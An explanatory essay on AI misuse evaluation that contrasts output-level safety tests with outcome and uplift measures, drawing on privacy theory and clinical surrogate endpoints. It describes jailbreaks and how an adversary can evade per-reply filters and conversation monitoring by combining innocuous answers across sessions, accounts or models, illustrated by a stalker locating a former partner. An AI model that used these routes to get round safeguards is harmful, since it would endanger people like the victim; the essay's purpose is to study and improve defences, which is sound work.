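# Measuring Outcomes Instead of Outputs in AI Misuse Evaluation

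## Outputs, outcomes and how misuse is usually tested

AI misuse evaluation tests how people could use AI models to cause harm, for instance through fraud, stalking, cyberattacks or making weapons. Developers run many of these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. Most of the tests assess single replies. A tester sends the model a request it should refuse, and a person or a program marks the reply as acceptable or harmful. A smaller group of tests measures what people manage to do with the model's help. The two kinds of test can produce opposite results for the same model.

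A woman leaves a violent partner and moves to a town she has mentioned to almost nobody. The man wants her address. A chatbot would probably refuse to find her, so over several days he asks it about places, photographs and public records instead. Each question is one a tourist, a house-hunter or somebody tracing a family tree might ask. The answers are accurate, and a safety reviewer who read any one of them would have no reason to object. But the man also knows her trade, her habits, her friends and roughly what rent she can afford. He combines the answers with this knowledge and with search engine results, works out where she lives, and goes to her home.

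Each reply in this story is an *output*, a single answer or action that a model produces. Actions count because current models also run programs and operate websites for their users. The *outcome* is what a person achieves or causes in the world with the model's help. *Outside information* is everything the user has besides the model's answer, including prior knowledge, search results, other models, tools and other people. The harm arises through *composition*, which means combining several answers, or answers and outside information, into something that none of them contains alone.

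The man's questions are also *dual-use*, or useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Nearly everyone who asks them has a decent reason, so a chatbot that refused them all would fail many people to obstruct one. This restricts what developers can achieve with *safeguards*, the refusal training, filters and account controls that limit harmful use. OpenAI describes the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra as layers: refusals learned in training, classifiers that screen traffic, and offline detection of abuse. A layer that examines one answer at a time would not block any of the answers in this story.

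An *output-level evaluation* classifies each answer on its own as acceptable or harmful. An *outcome-based evaluation* measures how much access to a model changes what people can accomplish towards causing harm.

### The standard test, step by step

The tester begins with a list of things the model should not do. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to standardise the procedure so that different groups could compare their results. Their list has 510 entries, covering harms such as cybercrime, harassment and copyright violation. They summarised the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote the entries by hand, looking for behaviour that most reasonable people would not want from a public model.

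Next the tester turns the entries into prompts. Some go to the model as plain requests and others as *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get a model past its refusal training by rewording the request or changing the model's settings. A judge then marks each reply 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The judge can be a person but is more often software: a script that searches for stock refusal phrases, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, or a second language model with written marking instructions.

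The *attack success rate* is the average of those marks. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, slightly simplified,

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where y is the unwanted behaviour, x₁ to x_N are the prompts that try to elicit it, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to prompt number i, and c is the judge. If 12 of 200 prompts succeed, the rate is 6%. When Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (the practice of attacking a system in order to find its faults), 66 of them used this measure.

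Developers tend to publish the reverse figure, the share of replies that pass. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports a "harmless response rate". This is the share of harmful prompts, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, for which the model's response did not facilitate the harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", calculated on conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. Both companies run these tests without the extra filters used in production, so the figures describe the model's own behaviour and leave out the filters' effect on what a user would see.

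Test results depend heavily on who or what judges the model's replies. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for fake news and writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that it is false. A script that looks for refusal phrases finds none and records a successful attack, while a human reader may decide that the headline could not plausibly hurt anyone. The script checks for what Wan and colleagues call instruction compliance, which is whether the model did as the request asked, while the human reader considers harmful consequence, which is whether the text could cause harm. Many papers never state which of the two they are meant to measure, and use whatever criterion came with an older dataset or classifier.

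Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the same difficulty in statistical terms. They treat each judge as a stand-in for an ideal success criterion, an "oracle" that would always classify a reply correctly but that testers generally can't access directly. The attack success rate estimates what the oracle would have found, and a poor judge makes that estimate poor. A criterion can also be precise but useless, as in their example of a tester who defines unsafe behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", which can be measured without error but has nothing to do with safety.

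Better judges would fix much of this, but they would not help the woman in hiding. Even the oracle, as Chouldechova and colleagues define it, uses only the prompt and the response to reach a verdict on the response. Its inputs don't include what the user already knew or did afterwards.

### Where the standard test earns its place

The test is cheap and quick because it needs no volunteers or laboratory, and software can mark thousands of replies without anyone reading them. A developer can also put the same list to each new version of a model and see whether the replies have got worse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises the field's reliance on such tests but acknowledges that they are fast, reproducible and increasingly standardised.

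Testing outputs also measures something the developer controls. After a bad result, a developer can retrain the model, rewrite the standing instructions that precede each conversation or tighten a filter, and then run the test again. Outcomes also depend on things no developer can change, such as what a stalker already knows about his former partner. For some harms, the output is nearly the whole outcome. A threatening message or a fake review needs little further work from the person who asked for it, so grading the text is a sensible way to test for these harms.

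Developers also test whole conversations as well as single replies. Anthropic runs conversations in which a second model plays a user who gradually steers towards something harmful, and it reports the share in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Its system card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentions a set of such conversations about tracking and surveillance, which is close to the case of the woman in hiding. OpenAI tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole exchange can make the user's intent clear, but typically no single message does. These tests might catch the man if he kept to one conversation and let his purpose show, but they would miss him if he spread his questions over several accounts or several companies' chatbots.

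Testing outputs can also overstate risk. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that red teaming usually stops as soon as harmful content appears. The testers do not check whether a user could act on the content, and they rarely compare it with what a motivated person could have done with a web search. A reply can therefore count as a successful attack even if it repeats what is in any public library. Mazeika and colleagues recognized this problem in 2024 and made sure that a good part of their list of harmful requests asked for things that a search engine could not easily supply. They did not require this of every entry, because developers may want a model to refuse a harmful request whether or not the answer is easy to find online.

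That policy is defensible for a developer, but it means the attack success rate mixes how often a model breaks its developer's rules with how often it gives someone a new ability. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar gap outside misuse, where a model's error rate doesn't measure whether users notice and correct the errors or pass them on.

### Uplift

To tell whether a model gave someone a new ability or only broke a rule, an evaluator has to compare people who have the model with people who do not. *Uplift* is the success of people or systems with access to a model minus the success of comparable ones without it. The *baseline* is the comparison group's resources and success rate. In the case of the woman in hiding, the right comparison is a man with the same search engine, patience and knowledge of her, but no chatbot. If he would have found her in the same week, the uplift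 is zero, even though the outcome is terrible.

Before choosing a baseline, the evaluator needs a *threat model*, a statement of who might do what harm, by what route and with what resources. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known kind of weapon. The other concerns a well-resourced team that wants a new kind of weapon and, without AI help, would have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A comparison group of students would suit the first threat model but be useless for the second.

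Suppose 5% of people complete a task without a model, and 17% of comparable people complete it with one. There are three common ways to state the result.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 17% − 5% | 12 percentage points |
| Ratio | 17% ÷ 5% | 3.4 times |
| Odds ratio | (17 ÷ 83) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) | about 3.9 |

The difference gives the number of additional successes, which is 12 for every 100 people who try. The ratio doesn't show this number, since a rise from 0.5% to 1.7% is also a factor of 3.4 but means only about one more success per 100 people. The odds ratio compares odds, which are successes divided by failures. It is often reported because a common statistical method for yes-or-no results produces it directly. It is close to the ratio when success is rare, but can be much larger when success is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% is a ratio of 1.6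 but an odds ratio of 4, and a reader who takes the latter to mean "four times as likely" will badly overestimate the effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio as the main measure, partly because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks that are scored differently. When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the calculation divides by zero. They treat the resulting infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model lets people do something they could not do at all before. In a small study, the ratio could be infinite by chance. If the true success rate without the model is 5%, a comparison group of 20 people will have no successes more than a third of the time. The difference can still be calculated when the comparison group has no successes, and it is what "uplift" means in the definition above.

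*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents other, varying uses of "uplift". The research organisation RAND has used the word for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The British government's AI safety institute tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another. A statement that a model "provides uplift" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which meaning the writer intended.

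### Three questions that are easy to confuse

System cards present several kinds of evidence together, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one question for an answer to another. The standard test checks whether a piece of text is harmful under a policy. To measure capability, evaluators use something like an exam to find out whether the model knows dangerous things. Whether access to the model makes harm more likely is a question about people, and answering it requires a baseline.

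Answering the first two questions requires different versions of the model. A refusal counts as a pass in a test of harmful answers, but it spoils a test of knowledge because a model that declines to answer looks the same as one that doesn't know the answer. For several of its weapons-related tests, Anthropic therefore used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse. Even if that version scored high, the released version could still refuse nearly everything.

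Knowledge tests are most informative when the model does badly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes suites of tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, and treats failure on them as evidence that a model lacks the capability to cause the corresponding harm. Success is harder to interpret, because it shows that the model can do the task but not whether a novice could get the knowledge out of it, spot the mistakes and act on the rest.

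Only a comparison between people with and without the model directly measures how much it helps. Ideally, people are assigned to the two groups at random, as in human trials. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists these trials, automated tests and expert red teaming as the three main methods for the gravest kinds of misuse. In red teaming, Anthropic's specialists work with the model and then rate how much uplift it gave. Their ratings are informed opinions about the difference a trial would measure, with no control group to check them against.

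A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. A model that recites a passage from a freely available manual has given a harmful answer, but it may have added almost nothing to what the reader could already do. A model that scores as well as a specialist on an exam may be of little use to a beginner who cannot tell when it is wrong. The chatbot that helped the man find the woman in hiding gave no harmful answer and needed no dangerous knowledge. Whether it made the harm more likely depends on how far he would have got without it.

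## Why harmless answers can add up to harm

Suppose a man is looking for his former partner and knows only that she lives in a town of 10,000 households. A chatbot answers three questions for him, and each answer rules out 90% of the remaining households, which leaves 10. A fact from a public record then rules out nine of those, leaving only hers.

| What he has | Households left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 |
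| Any one answer | 1,000 |
| Any two answers | 100 |
| All three answers | 10 |
| All three answers and the public fact | 1 |

A reviewer who checks the answers one at a time correctly finds that each leaves at least 1,000 households, and passes all three. But the reductions multiply, and four tenfold cuts take 10,000 households down to 1.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which is why information theory, the mathematics of how much a message reduces uncertainty, uses them. In natural logarithms, a tenfold cut in the number of possibilities is 2.30. Narrowing 10,000 households to one takes four such cuts, which add up to 9.21.

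The example assumes that the answers are independent, meaning that each one rules out the same share of the remaining households regardless of the other answers. Real clues often overlap. If one answer shows that she lives in a flat and another that she has no garden, the second rules out few of the households that remain after the first. A real search would therefore usually narrow more slowly than this one.

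*Beyond Disclosure*, a privacy law paper by KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), distinguishes this kind of harm from risk that merely accumulates. Two computer systems with weak security are worse than one, but an inspector could find and fix the weakness in either system by looking at it alone. With compositional harm, someone who reviews any single step will correctly find nothing wrong with it. The paper gives the example of a person who tells a friend a secret. The friend mentions it at dinner, and another guest repeats it to the person's employer.

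They set three conditions for compositional privacy harm. Each step is lawful by itself, the harm would not have happened if any step had been missing, and the steps together carry information out of the setting in which the person shared it, with a real effect on that person. The second condition is stricter than it looks. If the man lacked any one of his four facts, he would have ten households left, and he could visit them all if he were determined. Withholding one answer would slow him down but might not stop him.

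### The same problem in data privacy

Statisticians faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Organisations used to delete the names from people's records before publishing them and assume that nobody could tell whose records they were. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the searches of more than 650,000 users without their names, and *New York Times* reporters identified one of them. If only one person has the combination of attributes in a record, anyone who knows those attributes from another source can identify that person.

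Publishing only totals and averages can still expose individual people's data. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* describes an attack on US census statistics that rebuilds individual records from the published figures and then links them to real people. In response to the objection that an attacker can't tell which rebuilt records are accurate, the blog cites later research that ranks the records by how confident an attacker can be in them.

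In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a natural standard for such databases: nobody should learn anything about an individual from the database that they could not have learned without it. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork showed in 2006 that no useful database can meet this standard in general, because people can combine what it tells them with outside information. Her example in *Differential Privacy* supposes that a person's exact height is a sensitive secret, and that a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who knows that the American radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height, but could learn almost nothing about it from that fact alone.

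The average is an ordinary statistic, and someone could publish it without knowing that the remark existed. Leaving Terry Gross's record out of the database would not have protected her.

The general proof follows the same pattern:

1. A useful database must teach its users something that they could not have predicted. Suppose this is the number 4,817.
2. Since outsiders cannot predict the number, it can serve as a secret key.
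3. Add the key to a sensitive number, say 212. The sum is 5,029, and this becomes the outside information.
4. Somebody who has only the 5,029 learns next to nothing from it. Somebody who also has the database subtracts 4,817 and recovers the 212.

The theorem puts this as a difference between two probabilities:

Pr(breach, with the database and the outside information) − Pr(breach, with the outside information alone) ≥ Δ

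where Δ is a large constant. The theorem has technical conditions, chiefly that the database's answers are hard enough to predict and that the secret is hard to guess without help.

A public database gives the honest user and the attacker the same information, and as Dwork writes, "there is no decryption key to set them apart". Encryption avoids this problem because the intended recipient of a message holds a key and an eavesdropper doesn't. A developer has the same difficulty with a dual-use question as with a public database, because the tourist and the stalker type the same words and get the same answer.

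The theorem's practical importance is disputed. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) gave a fuller proof and acknowledged that it establishes only the existence of a single, "arguably contrived" adversary who holds exactly the right outside information. They concluded that "the obstacle is usefulness itself", but did not want anyone to give up on limiting disclosure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) are more sceptical, and point out in *Inferential or Differential* that the adversary in the proof is an idealised computer and that a human being may behave differently. These are fair limits, because the theorem rules out certifying a release as harmless by inspecting the release alone, but does not estimate how often real people hold the necessary outside information.

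### Limiting the added risk

Dwork's response was to replace the absolute standard with a relative one. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can change the results that a database gives. Take two databases that are identical except for one person's record. For any set of possible results S,

Pr(result in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in S, without it)

and the same holds with the two databases exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the promise. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11. If an insurer that consults the database would have refused a woman with a probability of 10% without her record, then including it can raise that to about 11% at most. The insurer may still refuse her, and the database may even be the reason, but her own record will have made little difference.

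The operator keeps the promise by adding random noise to each answer, but the risk adds up across answers. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 allow a total ε of 1, or a factor of about 2.7. To hold the total at 0.1, the operator has to add ten times as much noise to each answer.

Counting the questions can overstate the risk when the questions are related in certain ways. For example, if a table sorts people into categories and each person belongs in only one, adding a person changes only one count, by one. Dwork shows that the whole table then needs no more noise per count than a single question would.

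### Compilation in secrecy law

US officials can classify a collection of items that are each unclassified. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows this if the collection reveals an additional association or relationship that itself meets the standard for classification and that the separate items don't reveal. An earlier order had the same clause, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that the Chief of Naval Operations had told the US Navy's classifiers to pay more attention to it.

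Specialists disagree about whether this makes sense. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article, mostly opposes it because an adversary who can get the separate items can also assemble them. The chapter relies on what it calls the keystone principle, which holds that if a whole picture is secret, at least one of its pieces must be secret too. By this reasoning, if harmless-looking pieces give away a secret, someone misclassified a piece. The chapter makes an exception for collections to which the compiler has added expert judgment, for example in choosing what to include.

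The chapter also argues that releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so the total damage from releasing any number of them is zero. This argument fails for the same reason as the reviewer's check of the chatbot. The damage a fact can do depends on which other facts the reader already has, so nobody can determine the damage for each item separately and then add up the results.

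The keystone principle is harder to dismiss, but applying it to the man's search would require the chatbot to refuse at least one of his three questions. Many people ask each of those questions for good reasons, and the developer doesn't control the public record. If a user asked the chatbot to put the clues together, a reviewer could object to the reply because it would contain the secret, but the man puts them together in his own head, so there is no such reply to review.

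Even people who accept classification by compilation have trouble deciding where it should begin. The chapter describes a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, which leaves unclear whether the locations of 23 silos, or 499, should be secret. A developer that tolerated a few questions about a small town but objected to fifty would also have to choose a cutoff.

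### Forcing a forbidden answer or inferring one

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the privacy argument to language models and distinguishes two kinds of adversary by what each is trying to get.

A *security adversary* wants the model to produce a particular forbidden reply. Under the standard test, the model is secure if no prompt ever produces that reply. An *inferential adversary* wants to know the answer to a forbidden question, by any means. This adversary can ask permitted questions and infer the forbidden answer on their own. A model could therefore be perfectly secure against a security adversary and still be very useful to an inferential one.

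Some jailbreaks also spread a request over several messages, but they still aim to end with a forbidden reply, which an output filter may catch. An inferential adversary may never elicit a forbidden reply, which would leave the filter with nothing to catch.

To score the inferential adversary, Glukhov and colleagues compare what the adversary believed before and after using the model. They call the result *impermissible information leakage*:

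leakage = p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)]

Here p(before) and p(after) are the probabilities the adversary assigned to the correct answer at the start and at the end. The following three cases use natural logarithms.

| p(before) | p(after) | log[p(after) / p(before)] | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |

The first row could be a multiple-choice question with four options, where the adversary starts by guessing blindly. The other two rows show why the formula multiplies the logarithm by p(after). In both, the adversary becomes nine times as confident, so the logarithm is the same. But an adversary who ends at 0.9 nearly has the answer, while one who ends at 0.009 still has almost no idea. Weighting by the final belief makes the score in the 0.009 case about a hundredth of the score in the 0.9 case.

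If several answers would count as forbidden knowledge, the formula adds up the leakage for each of them. It does not count an adversary becoming certain of anything else, such as something harmless or a wrong answer that is not on the forbidden list. Mutual information, the more familiar measure from information theory, would include those changes of belief too.

The man's search can be scored the same way. Suppose he has already looked up the public fact, which leaves 1,000 households and gives him a 0.001 chance of picking hers.

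| Answers from the chatbot | p(after) | Leakage since the start |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Three | 1 | 6.91 |

Together, the three answers leak a hundred times as much as the sum of their separate leaks. Judged separately from this starting point, each leaks 0.02, and the three total about 0.07.

In an early experiment on language models that are now well out of date, Glukhov and colleagues found that asking innocuous questions and combining the answers generally yielded more forbidden information than a common jailbreak did. Newer automated tests also work by combining answers to innocuous questions.

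### Adding up the leaks

If a developer could guarantee that no single answer leaked more than a certain amount on average, it would be useful to know how much a series of answers could leak. Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper limit for this, known as a composition bound. For k answers, each with an expected leakage of at most ε,

total expected leakage ≤ k × ε + D

Here ε is a limit on leakage, not the ε of differential privacy. The dependence term D measures how closely the answers are related to one another once the truth about the forbidden question is fixed.

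The bound is consistent with the man's search, where three answers that each leaked 0.02 on their own leaked 6.91 together, because ε has to cover the worst case across every question users might ask and every set of beliefs they might start with. The worst case here is when the man has already narrowed the search to ten households. One more answer then raises the probability he gives the right household from 0.1 to 1, which is a leak of 2.30. Three times that is 6.91, the same as the combined leak. A developer who tested the same answer on a stranger to the town, with all 10,000 households still possible, would measure a leak of about 0.002 and set the limit a thousand times too low.

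In this example D is zero, because each answer is a fixed fact about the household. D is also zero if the answers vary at random but independently of one another, given the truth. D matters if, for example, one reply contains a random number and another contains the same number plus the woman's house number. If the random number comes from a wide enough range, each reply leaks almost nothing on its own. Subtracting the first from the second gives the house number, so D accounts for nearly all of the total leak. This is Dwork's construction again, except that a second reply replaces the outside information.

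We would not expect a chatbot to write such replies by accident. But the example shows that limiting what each answer can leak does not limit what a set of answers can leak, unless we also assume something about how the answers relate.

A developer might want to become stricter as a user's questions accumulate. The bound assumes the developer can't, because an adversary can start a new conversation for each question, leaving the system no history to consult. Monitoring across sessions relaxes that assumption, but only within one company's service. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* presents evidence that people can misuse several models together even when each model is safe by itself. One developer's limit doesn't cover the answers a user gets from other sources.

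### What a guarantee would cost

To show what it would take to enforce such a limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapt a technique for protecting people who answer sensitive survey questions. For every question, the system either returns the model's answer or returns nothing, at random. The probability of returning the answer is

t = ε / (the largest expected leak from any one answer)

or 1 if the fraction is larger than 1. Suppose that the worst answer would leak 1 unit and the developer allows 0.1 per answer. The system can then return only one answer in ten. If the 0.1 has to cover ten answers instead of one, each may leak just 0.01, and the system returns one in a hundred. Even that calculation assumes that the dependence term is zero.

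Honest users lose just as much. If an empty reply is worth nothing to them, the average value of the service falls to t times what it was. A chatbot that answers one question in ten therefore loses 90% of its value to them, and few people would use it.

Adversaries can also try again. If the model answers a question one time in ten, a person who asks it 22 times has about a 90% chance of getting an answer. The guarantee therefore depends on the developer being able to count attempts and cap them. A person with several accounts could get around a per-account cap.

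Random silence is a crude defence, and a developer would naturally look for one that left most users alone. Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general limit that applies to any defence with the same guarantee. Roughly, what an honest user can learn from an answer is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the permitted leak, ε
- the uncertainty about the user's own question that would remain even for somebody who knew the answer to the forbidden one
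- the amount that the answer shifts an adversary towards conclusions that are not forbidden

For most people the second quantity is large. Somebody who wants a recipe for lentil soup would still need one after learning the woman's address, so this limit still allows a useful answer. But a process server, whose job is to deliver court papers in person, may have papers for this woman and need the same address as the stalker. The second quantity is then zero, and a defence that keeps the address from the stalker must largely keep it from the process server too. People whose legitimate work is closest to the harm therefore lose the most.

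The size of the loss also depends on what the defender can see. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studied groups of AI agents in which each agent holds part of a person's private data and no agent can reveal the sensitive fact alone. In one defence, each agent tried to infer the questioner's intent before replying. This reduced leakage, but it hurt performance on innocent requests more than a defence in which the agents consulted one another before replying. The second defence balanced privacy and performance better. This is some evidence that defenders who share what they know can protect people with less harm to performance, though rival companies with separate chatbots have no obvious way to do the same.

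### Weak points in the argument

The analogy with privacy has an important limit, because some privacy researchers don't count learning general knowledge as a violation. Dalenius's standard and the leakage formula both compare what somebody believed before and after a release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper on the 2020 US census, calls that comparison problematic because it treats anything learned from a release as a privacy violation, even general knowledge such as the fact that smoking causes cancer. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork, Naor and colleagues take a similar view of a method for predicting people's ethnicity from their names and where they live. They write that "it is not a privacy compromise, it is science", because the prediction rests on a statistical relationship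 and is not a fact about the individual.

Differential privacy deals with this by protecting each person's record but not general facts. That solution doesn't work for much of AI misuse, because dangerous knowledge about weapons or hacking is often itself a general fact about how the world works, with no individual record to hide. Glukhov and colleagues instead use a list of forbidden conclusions. Learning that smoking causes cancer scores zero because nobody would put it on the list.

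The score therefore depends on the list of forbidden conclusions. This list is easy to write for a multiple-choice exam, because the forbidden conclusion is the correct option. Outside an exam, there may be many routes to the same harm, and an evaluator can list only the ones that come to mind. In the address example, if the list contains only the woman's exact address, narrowing the search from 1,000 households to ten scores only 0.46, compared with 6.91 for finding the address, even though ten addresses may be all the man needs.

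The formula also requires the adversary's initial beliefs, which greatly affect the result. The chatbot's three answers leak 6.91 to a man who has already found the public fact, but only 0.69 to a man who hasn't, because he is left with ten households. A developer can't know which man is asking. Glukhov and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiment because their adversary was a language model, so they could read the probabilities it assigned to each option. An evaluator can't do that with people and could only ask how confident they are, which people often judge poorly.

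Combining harmless answers is also harder for the user than the arithmetic suggests. The man in the example happens to ask three questions that each rule out nine tenths of the remaining households. Someone with less idea of what to look for might ask thirty and still not find the house. Errors also accumulate. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, all three are right 73% of the time, but a task that needs twenty correct answers gets them all only 12% of the time. A single wrong answer can rule out the right house, and the man may not notice until he has gone to the wrong one. Errors are less of an obstacle when models are more accurate or users can check the answers as they go.

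Finally, the formula measures knowledge gained, which may not lead to harm. In the published version of their paper, Glukhov and colleagues (2025) note that subject experts had not considered their test questions explicitly dangerous. A person who learns something dangerous may also lack the skill, money or nerve to act on it. The formula also doesn't measure uplift, because it only compares what the adversary knows before and after asking the questions. If a search engine would have given the man the same three facts that afternoon, the chatbot's answers would still have leaked 6.91, but the uplift would have been zero.

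## Naming the harm and choosing what to measure

To measure outcomes, an evaluator first has to decide which harm to test for. A usable threat model specifies the actor, the goal, the route, the steps at which people usually fail, and the harm. In the man's search for his former partner, most people would fail at the step of narrowing a town down to one street.

Published safety policies are often vague about the actor. Zhang compared how twelve developers describe the people who might use their models for weapons or cyberattacks. The AI company Magic gave one of the fullest descriptions: a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor at all. Zhang proposes describing every actor by technical skill, prior knowledge of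 the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

These details affect how to score the test. For instance, a tester can count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five tries, or at least once in a hundred. The second rule only makes sense for an actor who can pay for a hundred tries and has time to find the one that worked.

The steps at which people fail matter just as much, because help with an easy step adds little. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) built a method around these steps, which they call bottlenecks. They drew on more than 12,000 records of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks to select seven representative types of attack. They then used data from past breaches and experts' estimates to identify the stages that take attackers the most time, effort and skill, and chose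 tests for those stages. They found that existing tests concentrate on exploiting software flaws and often neglect how attackers study a target beforehand or avoid detection.

Rodriguez and colleagues measure time and required skill as well as success. This matters when the actor is already capable. Finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months. If a model cut that to a week, a study that recorded only whether the expert eventually succeeded would find no uplift.

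### The ladder of endpoints

An *endpoint* is the result that a study counts as success. It can be close to the model's text, close to the harm, or at one of several steps in between.

| Endpoint | In the man's search | What it costs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct knowledge | Right answers to exam questions about tracing people | Very little, since software can mark the answers | Whether anyone can use the knowledge |
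| Usable plan | A search plan that a professional investigator thinks would work | Experts' time to mark each plan | Whether the person could carry it out |
| Working component | A correct shortlist of streets | A realistic test setting | The other steps, and joining them together |
| Completed safe stand-in task | The address of a volunteer who agreed to the search | Participants, supervision, ethics review and often months of work | Real motives, real victims and the fear of arrest |
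| Real event | He finds her | Somebody has already come to harm | Often, which model helped and how much |

Measures close to a model's output are popular because they take few resources, but a good result on one may not carry over to the next step toward a real-world outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that wrote functional code, but people still had to put considerable effort into fixing it before they could use it in a real project. That code would pass a test for a working component but not a test for a finished job.

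Studies with people are slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethics review, experiments and analysis could take weeks to months, and researchers have to watch participants directly, both for safety and to collect data. It also says that whether participants work alone or in groups should match the threat model.

Real events are the only endpoint that captures the whole harm, but they are poor evidence about any particular model because criminals hide what they do and incident reports rarely identify the model they used.

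### What makes a stand-in valid

Any measurement short of a real event is a *surrogate endpoint*, a stand-in for a harm that a test cannot ethically or practically produce. Medicine has used surrogates for decades because waiting for patients to die or recover is slow and expensive.

The best-known failure involves heart drugs. People with a certain kind of irregular heartbeat have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications, so doctors expected that suppressing the irregular beats after a heart attack would save lives. Three drugs suppressed the beats well, US regulators approved them for severe cases, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a later trial that counted deaths. In that trial, 63 patients taking either of two of these drugs died, compared with 26 in the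 matching placebo group.

Fleming and DeMets conclude that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A valid surrogate must be correlated with the outcome, and the treatment's effect on the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole net effect on the outcome. The first requirement is usually easy to check, but the second often fails.

The same thing can happen in a misuse test. Suppose 100 would-be fraudsters try to trick someone by phone. Without a model, 30 can write a convincing script, and ten of those can also keep a stranger's trust during a call. With a model, 90 can write the script, but the model doesn't make them any better at keeping a stranger's trust.

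| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Write a convincing script | 30 | 90 |
| Can keep a stranger's trust | 10 | 10 |
| Succeed | 10 | 10 |

Without the model, a third of the people with good scripts succeed at fraud and nobody else does, so a good script looks like an excellent predictor of success. With the model, 90 people have good scripts. An evaluator who applied the same rate would expect 30 successes, but there are still only ten. The model raises the share of people with good scripts by 60 percentage points but doesn't increase successful fraud.

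The script test can also underestimate the harm. If the model coached people through the call but didn't improve their scripts, successful frauds might rise from 10 to 25 while the script test showed no change.

Fleming and DeMets list four reasons why surrogates fail, and each has a counterpart in misuse testing:

- The surrogate may not cause the outcome. People who score well on an exam may succeed because they also have years of practice, which a chatbot can't give them.
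- The help may improve only one of several things the outcome depends on, as with the scripts.
- The help may take a path that the surrogate doesn't register, as with the coaching.
- The help may have side effects. A model that is confidently wrong could cost someone weeks, and records of the conversations could lead the police to them.

Medical researchers check a surrogate by comparing its results with real outcomes across many completed trials. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020) say blood pressure passed this check for drugs that lower it, but warn that a surrogate validated for one class of drugs may fail for another. By the same reasoning, a stand-in task that worked for chatbots may not work for AI agents, which carry out steps themselves and so may remove a different bottleneck.

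For the gravest harms, nobody can run the trial that would validate the surrogate. As a substitute, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers describe tasks along many dimensions, measure how similar they are, and check that results on a stand-in predict results on other, similar safe tasks. Their example threshold is an R² above 0.25, meaning the stand-in accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the other results. An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. In the cancer trials that DeMets and colleagues discuss, tumour shrinkage had a correlation of 0.57 with survival, and the reviewers of those trials advised against using it as the main endpoint. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but 0.25 looks like a low threshold, and the dangerous task itself remains untested even when a stand-in meets it.

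A more modest approach is to measure a step that nobody can skip and most people fail. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes a similar condition in medicine, called causal necessity, under which a treatment can affect the outcome only if it has affected the surrogate. In the fraud example, ten people can keep a stranger's trust. If a model doesn't change that number, no more than ten people can succeed, however much it helps with the other steps.

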